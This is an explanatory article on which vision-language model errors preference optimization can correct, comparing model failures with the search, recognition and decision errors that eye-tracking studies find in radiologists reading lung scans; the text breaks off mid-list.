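# Which Errors of Vision-Language Models Preference Optimization Can Correct

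## How vision-language models answer and how preference training changes them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Such models describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about medical scans, but they also make mistakes about what an image contains. Developers often try to reduce those mistakes with preference optimization. They collect pairs of answers to the same question, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

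A user shows a model a chest X-ray with a small nodule, a rounded spot in the lung that is sometimes an early cancer, and asks whether there is a nodule. The model answers no. Preference training then pairs this answer with the correct one and labels it the worse of the two. The next time, the model may well answer yes, but what has changed inside it depends on why it was wrong. It may have failed to register the spot, registered it without identifying it as a nodule, or identified it and still answered no (in human readers, radiologists call these search, recognition and decision errors). Training the model towards the other answer is obviously the right remedy only in the last case.

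Misses of this kind are common. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models yes-or-no questions about a public collection of chest X-rays. On 432 images with a nodule, the medical model Lingshu answered yes to 54% and Google's MedGemma to 43%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general-purpose model on which Lingshu is built, answered yes to 1.2%, and HuatuoGPT-Vision, another medical model with the same base, answered yes to only one image. When the prompt demanded a one-word answer, HuatuoGPT-Vision's rate rose to 79%, but its false alarm rate rose by about as much, so it was hardly any better at telling X-rays with nodules from those without. The worry is that preference training may also change a model's answers without improving its reading of the images, while taking more computation than rewording a prompt.

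### From image to answer

Most vision-language models have a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, describe a typical design. Software resizes the image and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and mixes information between patches so that each vector also reflects the patch's surroundings. The projector, a small two-layer network, merges the vectors from each block of two by two patches into one and converts it to the format the language model uses for words. Each resulting vector is called an image token and represents an area of 28 by 28 pixels.

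From there the image gets no special treatment. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, the image tokens simply take their place in the language model's context like the vectors of any other token. The layers of the language model process them together with the question, and the last layer assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The model picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

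$$\pi(y \mid x, v) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ the question, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ the $t$-th piece of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ all the pieces before it. For a yes-or-no question, the first piece almost entirely determines the answer. Kale and Bajwa found that on the nodule images, Qwen2.5-VL gave "Yes" only 0.134 of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

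A nodule can get lost early in this chain. MedGemma's encoder turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 256 tokens, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), or one token for every 56 by 56 pixels. If the image spans 35 centimetres of the patient, a nodule one centimetre wide is about 26 pixels across and fills less than a quarter of the area behind one token. The language model receives information about the nodule only through that token and any traces in neighbouring ones. If the encoder and projector lose that information, no later layer can restore it, and the model's answer can draw only on the rest of the image. Low resolution does not fully explain misses, however. When Kale and Bajwa doubled the image side from 512 to 1,024 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL still detected none of 100 cases of collapsed lung.

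Some designs separate the vision encoder and the language model less clearly. Qwen3-VL also feeds vectors from three intermediate levels of its encoder into the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). A few experimental models have no separate vision encoder, which makes it harder to say where perceiving stops and answering starts.

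### Which parts training updates

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers can freeze any part of the model so that its parameters don't change. According to Shapourian and colleagues, developers usually train the projector first with everything else frozen, then train all parts together on questions and instructions. The Qwen Team trained all parts of Qwen3-VL in this second step, on more than two trillion tokens of data. *Byte Language Models* (2026) instead follows the recipe of LLaVA, a widely copied open model, and keeps the vision encoder frozen throughout.

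Developers commonly freeze the encoder during preference training. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) freezes the encoder and projector and trains only small add-on matrices, known as adapters, in the language model. *HEED* (2026) puts adapters on every part except the encoder. Developers often freeze the encoder during reinforcement learning too. For example, *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) trained the encoder during two of its supervised stages, then froze it and the projector for the reinforcement stage.

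In *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain that freezing the encoder saves computation and protects visual features that already work. To test whether freezing hurts performance, they trained a model to write alt-text, the short image descriptions that blind users rely on, with the encoder either frozen or trainable in the supervised stage and in the preference stage. Under ordinary preference training, freezing made little difference on images from Pinterest. All four combinations scored between 31.3 and 32.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written text. But word overlap in short captions is a crude measure of whether a model picks up small details, so this result is weak evidence about how freezing affects the detection of nodules.

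When the encoder and projector are frozen, the X-ray produces the same image tokens before and after training, so any gain must come from how the language model uses them. Perception could still improve somewhat, because the language model's own layers do part of the identifying. They could learn to respond to a pattern in the image tokens that they did not respond to before.

### Supervised fine-tuning, reward models and DPO

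Preference training usually starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given good answers. For an image, a question and a good answer, the loss (the quantity that training lowers) is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters under training. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable. In the nodule case the good answer would be "Yes", and the model would get no rejected answer for contrast. The sum runs over the words of the answer only. Nothing in it states what the image tokens ought to contain, so the encoder, where it is trainable, gets its correction second-hand, through the words.

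Learning from human preferences adds the contrast. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the older method, which has two further steps after supervised fine-tuning. First the model writes two answers to each prompt, people mark the better one, and developers fit a reward model, a second network that assigns each answer a score $r$. It assumes that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability

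$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means 88%. In the next step the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring ones. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

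DPO, short for direct preference optimization, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the model that does best under the penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ sums over all possible answers, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only the probabilities of the two models. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, add the image to these probabilities. The loss for one pair is then easiest to read in two steps. The first measures how far training has shifted the log-probability of an answer $y$:

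$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, v) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)$$

The second compares the shifts of the two answers:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

- $v$ is the image and $x$ the question.
- $y_w$ is the better answer (w for "winning") and $y_l$ the worse ("losing") one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training; $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning.
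- $s(y)$ is positive if the answer has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less so; $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly a given shift in probability counts. With a small $\beta$ the model has to move further from the reference for the same fall in loss.
- $\sigma$ is the function defined above, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

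The nodule question serves as a worked example. "Yes" is the better answer and "No" the worse, and we assume that their probabilities sum to 1. Before training, "Yes" has a probability of 0.134, the value from Qwen2.5-VL. Chen and Li use $\beta = 0.1$, as does *HEED*. The second and third columns of figures show what happens if training raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.60 and then to 0.90.

| | Start | Later | Later still |
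|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.134 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "No" | 0.866 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Shift $s$ for "Yes" | 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Shift $s$ for "No" | 0 | −0.77 | −2.16 |
| β times the difference | 0 | 0.227 | 0.406 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.586 | 0.510 |
| Weight of this pair in the next update | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

At the start the two models are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $\log 2$. By the middle column the model has switched its answer from no to yes. The last row comes from the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive. Each update makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, and the update has more weight the more wrongly the model ranks them. At this value of $\beta$ the weight falls slowly, so the pair continues to affect training well after the answer has flipped.

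None of these numbers depends on why "Yes" became more probable. A model that has learned to detect the nodule and a model that now answers "Yes" to any chest X-ray get the same loss on this pair. Pairs with an X-ray without a nodule and "No" as the better answer would distinguish the two models, if the training set has enough of them. This is a practical concern because Chen and Li found that during DPO the preferred answers gained more log-probability without the image than with it.

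### Preference pairs and outcome rewards

*S2H-DPO* (2026) notes that DPO's simplicity has made it a popular choice for vision-language models. Its main rival is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The training set in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows the sort of material this needs: 16,384 competition mathematics problems, each in the form of an image, with a reference answer for checking. (The freezing there is the reverse of the usual one. Only the projector learns, between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model.)

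Standard DPO trains the model on a fixed set of preference pairs, without scoring new answers along the way. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers throughout training. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), it generates eight per prompt, and a reward function scores them, partly on format.

For a yes-or-no question about a nodule, preference comparisons and outcome rewards provide nearly the same signal, since the same label can supply both. They differ more when answers are longer. Suppose two reports both conclude that a nodule is present, but one places it in the wrong lung. An outcome reward based on the conclusion scores them equally, while an annotator comparing them can mark the report with the wrong location as worse. The annotator can also prefer a report for its tone or length, which a check of the final answer ignores.

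### The claim in a weak and a strong form

Perception here means taking in a detail and identifying it. Answer selection means choosing a reply based on what the model has identified. The claim being tested has a weak form, that preference training usually changes answer selection most, and a strong form, that preference training cannot improve perception.

The strong form is false if even one model can be shown to learn, from training on pairs, to distinguish images it could not tell apart before. Experiments with frozen encoders make the strong form look more plausible than it may be, because freezing the encoder rules out one way for the model to improve. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) provides some evidence against the strong form, reporting stronger and more localized visual representations after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The weak form is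 a claim about proportions, and testing it requires measuring perception separately from answering, on more than one model.

### How far perception still limits the best models

The distinction matters because current models still misread images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

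The team wrote the questions to be hard for models. It kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and then wrote variants that tested the same skill with different details. Four people answered each starting question without tools, and the team dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. After further quality checks, 136 families of four questions remained. People answered the starting questions in these families correctly 91% of the time. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image. Every model answered each question six times, also without tools.

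The five top-ranked models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter score, the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the same five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18 models tested, sorted all the models' wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception. The largest categories were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). A second model attributed 72% of the same failures to perception, though no human annotators validated the labels. Extra reasoning did little for these errors. When the team cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions.

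The 73% comes from questions that were chosen because models failed them. Of these questions, 58% contain an image, and the weaker models contribute most of the errors, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a strict score of 90.2% on vision, about level with its 88.9% on reasoning and language. For the runner-up, GPT-6.2 Sol, vision was still the weakest area, at 81.7% against 96.0% for mathematical and algorithmic questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses. Perception therefore remains a limit for most leading models, though much less of one for the best.

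The label "visual perception" is based on the model's answer, so it cannot show which stage of processing caused the error. Repeated tries offer a hint. Across all question types, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in the strict score to questions a model missed on all six tries, and half to questions it got right on only some tries. A model that counts the mugs correctly on two of six tries was given the same picture each time. Unless those two answers were lucky guesses, the information it needed was available, and training can favour the correct answers it already produces. Questions a model misses every time are harder for preference optimization to correct.

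## Search, recognition and decision errors in radiologists

In people too, a wrong answer alone does not show which step failed. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) reports that radiologists leave up to 30% of small abnormalities, such as lung nodules, out of their reports on chest X-rays, yet can see them once someone points them out. The information was therefore on the film, and the reader was able to use it. Asking the reader afterwards what went wrong helps little, because people remember poorly where they looked. In an experiment described in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019), people looked at a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. Their clicks were no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked.

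Researchers therefore record radiologists' gaze with an eye tracker. The device shines infrared light on the eye and computes the direction of gaze from the reflection on the cornea and the centre of the pupil (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). The eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second and then jump to the next. Each rest is called a fixation, and the eyes see sharp detail only near the fixated point. For each missed nodule, the recording shows whether the eyes ever rested close to it and for how long (the dwell time).

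### The 1978 study

In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody classified missed lung nodules by where readers looked and for how long. Readers searched chest films for nodules while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The team counted a miss as a search error if no fixation came near the nodule. They counted it as a recognition error if the reader's eyes rested on the nodule only briefly, assuming the reader had not separated it from the ribs and vessels around it. They counted it as a decision error if the reader looked at the nodule for a long time, assuming the reader had picked it out as suspicious and then wrongly dismissed it.

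Brunyé and colleagues give the cut-offs as 2.8 degrees of visual angle for distance and 600 milliseconds for time. At 63 centimetres from the image, the viewing distance in the team's later experiments, 2.8 degrees is about 3 centimetres. Carmody and colleagues put the distance at 3 degrees. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives the time limit as about half a second, and *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) gives it as one second. A nodule that a reader looked at for 700 milliseconds and missed is a decision error under the 600-millisecond limit but a recognition error under the one-second limit, so percentages from different studies are only loosely comparable.

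About 30% of the missed nodules were due to search errors, 25% to recognition errors and 45% to decision errors. The readers had looked at the nodule in the last two groups, which make up about 70% of the misses.

These percentages probably rest on few cases. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), who reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, list two readers and a detection rate of 85% for the 1978 experiment. At that rate, the two would have needed to look for more than 130 nodules between them to miss 20. Even with 20 misses, the true share of decision errors could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds. Wu and Wolfe report similar proportions in a variety of studies, and Wolfe writes that researchers have traditionally taken the three errors to be about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. This later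 work supports the finding that readers look at most of what they miss, but not any exact ranking of the three errors.

### How the split changes with the task

Ribs, vessels and nodules overlap in the single flat image of a chest film, so a radiologist can look straight at a nodule and find it ambiguous. A CT scan is a stack of thin slices that the radiologist scrolls through, which mostly removes the overlap but leaves far more to search. Williams and Drew cite an estimate that a nodule of 4 to 10 millimetres fills 0.01% or less of the volume of a typical chest CT, and it is visible on only a handful of slices. One would expect radiologists to make more search errors and fewer decision errors on CT than on film.

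*Searching in Three Dimensions* (Drew, Vo and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which five radiologists had three minutes to search each of 12 shortened lung scans, which contained an average of ten artificial nodules each. Of the nodules they missed, the radiologists never fixated 46%, fixated 44% briefly and looked at only 9% for long. The team warned that this last group, the decision errors, may be small because the artificial nodules were easy to identify.

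How radiologists scroll also matters. In a larger study of 24 radiologists by the same group, "drillers" kept their eyes on one region while scrolling quickly through the depth of the lung, while "scanners" looked all over each slice before moving slowly to the next. Van De Luecht and Reed put search errors at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers, and Williams and Drew report that drillers made more recognition errors. Drillers also read more chest CTs in an ordinary week (about 45 against 20), so their strategy may not fully explain their better results.

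*Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (Rubin and colleagues, 2015) measured how much of the lung radiologists search. Thirteen radiologists read 40 lung scans with 157 artificial nodules, each 5 millimetres wide. The team counted lung tissue as searched if it was within about 3 centimetres of a gaze point. By this measure, readers searched an average of 26.7% of the lung in a little over three minutes per scan. The searched part contained 86 to 143 of the nodules, depending on the reader, and readers reported 47% to 82% of those.

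Those figures allow a rough estimate of the share of an individual reader's misses that were search errors. The reader with the lowest success inside the searched region found 47 of the 100 nodules there and never looked near the other 57, so about half of that reader's 110 misses were search errors. The reader with the highest success found 103 of 124, and about 33 of that reader's 50 or so misses, or some 60%, were search errors. So readers of the same scans can differ both in how often they miss nodules and in why. Readers who searched more of the lung also tended to find more nodules overall, with a moderate correlation of 0.62.

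The proportions of search and recognition errors differ again in other organs. Breast tomosynthesis uses X-rays to produce images of slices of the breast. In a tomosynthesis study that Williams and Drew describe, missed microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) were split about equally between search and recognition errors, while most missed masses were recognition errors. In CT colonography, where the reader moves through a computer reconstruction of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors.

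Decision errors thus seem to become rarer when images come in slices, because slices are less ambiguous than flat films, even if the readers' judgement is no better. This casts some doubt on the large share of decision errors found in 1978. If a reader studied a spot on a flat film for a long time and then did not report it, the film may not have shown whether the spot was a nodule or two crossing vessels.

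### Second abnormalities that readers look at and miss

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become less likely to report another. This effect is called satisfaction of search, after an early explanation that readers feel satisfied and stop looking. Samuel and colleagues (1995) tested it in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search* by recording observers' eye positions as they read chest images. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that the observers had fixated on about 90% of the targets they missed, and that recognition errors were 20% more common when an image contained several abnormalities. The observers spent less time on those images, but they had at most 30 seconds for each image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so the time comparison is hard to interpret.

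Berbaum and colleagues (1998), in *Role of Faulty Visual-Search in the Satisfaction of Search Effect*, compared gaze on the same abnormality with and without an artificial nodule elsewhere in the film. When the extra nodule was present and readers missed the original abnormality, they had looked at it for 9.4 seconds. When the nodule was absent and they reported the abnormality, they had looked at it for 9.5 seconds. Too little looking therefore cannot explain the misses. (Berbaum's group later separated cases in which readers just become more reluctant to report anything.)

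The mix of errors here also depends on the type of examination. Wu and Wolfe cite a chest film study in which 35% of such misses were recognition errors, 58% were decision errors and very few were search errors. In some abdominal examinations they cite, however, readers mostly failed to look in the right place. When non-experts searched for faint letters on a screen, search errors were the largest group, at 37.8%. Another 24.3% were assigned to a new category, resource depletion, in which the first target apparently occupied working memory needed for the second.

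### What dwell time can prove

The boundary between recognition and decision errors depends on dwell time alone, and there are good reasons to distrust it.

No single dwell-time limit suits every case. Adamo and colleagues point out that some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. Experts also dwell on nodules for less time than trainees, and Williams and Drew note a matching shift in experts from decision errors to recognition errors. A fixed limit could produce that shift merely because experts work faster. Across the studies that Van De Luecht and Reed collected, average dwell times on missed nodules range from 0.31 to 3.10 seconds. With a limit of 600 milliseconds, a typical miss at the low end would count as a recognition error and a typical miss at the high end as a decision error, regardless of why the readers missed the nodules.

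There may be no natural boundary between recognition and decision errors. Cain and colleagues, whose work Williams and Drew summarize, recorded thousands of trials of a search task with several targets and set the boundary from the data, at about a quarter of the usual value in radiology. They found little sign that errors on either side of it were of different kinds. The data fit better with a model of gradual decision-making, in which an observer looking at an item gathers evidence from moment to moment, reports the item once the total passes a threshold, and misses it by moving on too soon. On this account, misses after 300 and 900 milliseconds differ only in degree.

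A long dwell also does not show that the reader recognized anything. Brunyé and colleagues note that people look longer at things they cannot make out. In one chest film study they cite, readers spent more time on places they wrongly called nodules than on real nodules they reported correctly. Berbaum's group instead asked radiologists to describe their search aloud. Adamo and colleagues report that when the group sorted misses by what readers said instead of how long they looked, fewer counted as decision errors and more as recognition errors. Talking also led these radiologists to miss fewer second abnormalities, perhaps because they worked more deliberately.

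Defenders of the classification can point to what the eyes do during a long dwell. Carmody and colleagues first flashed film images for 60 to 480 milliseconds at three people who were already looking at the spot in question, and asked them whether it held a nodule. Their accuracy on nodules rose until the flash lasted 180 milliseconds, then levelled off at about 84%. For the least visible nodules, it reached only 53% even at 480 milliseconds. Looking at the nodule itself for longer than 180 milliseconds did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the missing information was elsewhere on the film.

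In the next experiment, four radiologists searched some of the same images freely. Carmody and colleagues looked for comparative scans, in which the eyes leave a nodule, jump at least 5 degrees away and then return. Radiologists made these scans on 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence and 86% of those they fixated but did not report. On normal films, the same movement occurred only 59 times in 94 trials, even counting returns to any spot, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The team concluded that the readers had recognized the unreported nodules as possible abnormalities and decided not to report them.

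This is the best evidence that decision errors are a real category, and it is more convincing than dwell time alone. However, a reader who looks back and forth between a nodule and the end of a rib has noticed the nodule and is still trying to work out what it is. If the reader settles on "rib", they have attended to the nodule without identifying it, so the evidence does not justify calling the miss a decision error.

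Some errors classed as search errors may be recognition or decision errors, because people can detect things without looking straight at them. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, radiologists who saw a chest film for 200 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement, still classified about 70% of cases correctly. Others could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones better than chance after 250 milliseconds, even when the image showed only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other. They could not locate the abnormality, so their impression came from the general texture of the tissue. A reader might also notice a nodule out of the corner of the eye and reject it without ever looking at it directly, which an eye tracker would record as a search error.

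The result also depends on how large an area researchers assume a reader can take in around each fixation. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* notes that studies of flat images have used a circle 5 degrees across, but uses 2.5 degrees for CT because the right value for CT is unknown. A circle half as wide covers a quarter of the area, so some nodules that counted as fixated with the larger circle are counted as never examined.

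For small nodules in CT, however, the evidence supports the category well. In the study by Rubin and colleagues, 990 of 992 correctly reported nodules lay within about 3 centimetres of a gaze point, so readers hardly ever reported a nodule they had not looked near. Peripheral vision seems to have helped by guiding where they looked. The team had placed the nodules at random, so 26.7% of the lung would on average contain only 42 of them by chance. Every reader's searched region contained at least 86, so something must have drawn their eyes towards nodules before they looked at them directly.

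### The gorilla in the lung scan

Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe created the hardest case for the classification in 2013. They asked 24 radiologists to search a series of lung CT scans for nodules, and inserted a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice the gorilla, although it appeared in five slices and viewers spotted it easily in several control conditions.

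The radiologists who missed the gorilla spent nearly six seconds on average on the slices that contained it, and their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds. Wu and Wolfe therefore class most of these misses as recognition errors and consider decision errors quite unlikely, though they stress that there are only 20 cases. The average also doesn't show how many of these radiologists never looked at the gorilla.

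The missed gorilla is an odd recognition error, because the usual explanation, that the reader could not separate the target from the background, hardly applies to something so large and dark. Wu and Wolfe attribute the failure to attention. The radiologists were looking for something small, white and round, and a gorilla has none of these features. A warning that the scan might contain something strange would probably have been enough, without better eyesight or more practice at spotting gorillas. The term "recognition error" therefore covers at least two different failures that produce the same eye-tracking record. A reader may be unable to tell the target from its surroundings, or may be able to do so but be looking for something else.

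Several radiologists have objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas a doctor looking for pneumonia knows that a nodule is possible. Wu and Wolfe accept the point and have since built a laboratory task in which people look for three specific pictures and for anything in a few broad categories, such as animals or hats. Participants miss more than 30% of the category targets, even though they know to look for them. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology studies of the phenomenon, some of which used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

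### Which aids correct which errors

If the three categories describe real differences, an aid aimed at one step should mainly reduce errors at that step. In the clearest test, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski (1990) recorded readers' eye movements as they searched chest films, then showed each film again with circles around the places where the reader had dwelt for more than a second. Performance rose by 16% with the circles and did not change when readers took a second look without them.

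The circles marked only where a reader's gaze had lingered and added no information about the lung, yet readers revised some of their conclusions after seeing them. They found more real nodules without raising more false alarms. Many circles must have surrounded normal tissue, so readers were not just accepting every marked spot. The information they needed was available on the first viewing. They may have made decision errors then, or they may not have recognized the nodules until they looked again. Since the method circles only long dwells, it cannot help with nodules that a reader never looked at or passed over quickly. The study had only three readers, according to Van De Luecht and Reed, and Wu and Wolfe note that telling people where they have looked has not helped much in other settings.

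Making people look everywhere has mostly not helped to correct search errors. Carmody and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which radiologists viewed chest films in six separate pieces, which should have ensured fuller coverage. The radiologists found no more nodules than with the whole film and reported 37% more false ones. The false reports probably increased because readers could no longer compare a doubtful spot with normal structures elsewhere. One radiologist switched between pieces to make these comparisons, and had about the same false alarm rate under both conditions. Van De Luecht and Reed report that, in another study, training people to view films in a fixed order increased their coverage but did not improve their detection rate. These results make sense for chest films, where search errors are the smaller part of the problem. Fuller search may help more on CT, where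 readers who searched more of the lung found more. Drew and colleagues suggest teaching CT readers to search the lung completely, but they did not test this.

Showing people where to look works better, at least on the same images. In an experiment described by Brunyé and colleagues, novice radiographers located nodules on chest films better after watching a recording of another person's eye movements than when they searched on their own. It made no difference whether the recording came from an expert or another novice, as long as that person had found the nodule, so it seems to have worked mainly as a pointer. In a different study, medical students watched videos of infants with epilepsy while a spotlight followed an expert's gaze and blurred the rest of the picture, and their diagnoses improved. Neither result shows that people learned to identify things they could not identify before. Brunyé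 and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such training carries over to unfamiliar cases, which radiologists have to read without a pointer.

Marks from older detection software also point to suspicious places, but they did little to help radiologists find second abnormalities. Adamo and colleagues report no difference in these misses between films with and without computer marks, though they note a study with a contrary result. Contrast dye, which makes some structures stand out, increased such misses, perhaps because the bright areas drew attention away from darker ones. Checklists apparently didn't help either. The sentence in which Adamo and colleagues report this seems to be missing a "not", but they go on to discuss why checklists might not work when an image holds several targets. The most reliable remedy, tested in laboratory searches with simple shapes, was to remove the first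 target once a person had found it. People then found the second target more often. They had one fewer item to keep in mind, and the second target's appearance had not changed.

Changing the type of image can help readers identify abnormalities. Williams and Drew report that readers of CT and tomosynthesis generally find more real abnormalities and raise fewer false alarms than readers of flat images. But they also take longer and cover less of the image, and the extra detail helps only in the parts they examine. In one comparison, flat images were still better for spotting microcalcifications.

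Current AI support has much better evidence behind it than the older computer marks. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Screening with AI therefore told cancer from healthy tissue better. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial does not show which stage of reading improved. The software may have directed radiologists to places they would have skipped, or changed their minds about places they had already examined, and either would have raised the detection rate.

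## What the three errors correspond to in a model

Researchers cannot track a vision-language model's eyes, but they can examine it in two ways that are impossible with a radiologist. They can read its internal vectors, and they can repeat a question with one thing changed, because the model does not remember the first attempt.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, sorted errors in a similar way by asking repeated questions. When a model left an important object out of its description of a scene, they asked whether it could see anything at that spot, and then what the thing was. A model that saw nothing had made a detection error, and one that gave the wrong name had made a recognition error. If it named the object correctly, it had seen the object but failed to mention it. On 200 photographs and film stills,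 recent models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 made almost none of these errors. One weakness of the method is that a follow-up question tells the model where to look and hints that something is there. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) instead classifies errors from the reasoning that models write down while reading medical images. But written reasoning is also output, and it may not reflect what happened inside the model.

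### Where the comparison with radiologists breaks down

A radiologist sees sharp detail only near the point of fixation, whereas a vision encoder processes all patches at once and in equal detail. Strictly speaking, a model never leaves part of an image unexamined, but it can lose detail when software shrinks the image or the projector merges patches.

This usually happens without regard to the question, because in most current models the image tokens come before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones. The vectors at the image positions are therefore the same whatever the user asks, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*. A radiologist working this way would have to take notes on the whole film before hearing the question, then answer from the notes. Putting the task first changes the image vectors. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual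 Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could then predict from an object's image vectors whether the task referred to that object, but performed at chance without the task text.

Attention, the weight a token gives to each earlier token when drawing information from it, is the closest thing to gaze in a model. But looking at a spot gives a radiologist finer detail, while attending to an image token adds nothing to what its vector already holds. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) asked models about text in photographs and measured attention to the area that contained the answer. In most layers, that area received more attention than others of the same size, and about as much when the model was wrong as when it was right. If attention were equivalent to gaze, the wrong answers would not count as search errors, yet many of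 them disappeared when the team enlarged the area. In *LookWise*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that attention can also spread across neighbouring objects or drift to a conspicuous one.

Dwell time has no counterpart in a model, since every patch passes through the same number of layers. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four models, including GPT-4o, on finding the odd one out among six geometric figures. The models did worse on concepts that took people longer (a correlation of −0.73 across 37 concepts). Unlike the models, people could spend more time on a hard figure. Newer models can write longer reasoning, but Kelly and colleagues found that this helped little on visual questions.

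Finally, the language model does some of the recognizing itself. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied how models identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. They stopped the patches that showed the part from exchanging information with the rest of the image inside the encoder. The language model made up for most of the loss, and identification dropped sharply only when they blocked the exchange there too. In the largest model, blocking the last six of the encoder's 24 layers made almost no difference, while blocking the last 18, which left the first six intact, did about as much damage as blocking all 24. The unrecoverable loss therefore seems more likely to come from the middle layers than from the first six, where the paper locates it.

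A weak signal in the encoder therefore does not prove that the whole model failed to identify something. How far this applies to nodules is unclear, because the animals and people in this experiment filled at least a fifth of the image.

### Definitions for a model

Since gaze is unavailable, the definitions rest on what the vectors contain.

- In a search error, the image tokens carry too little detail about the relevant place, and an enlarged crop of that place repairs the answer.
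- In a recognition error, the place reaches the model at adequate resolution, but no layer's vectors identify what is there.
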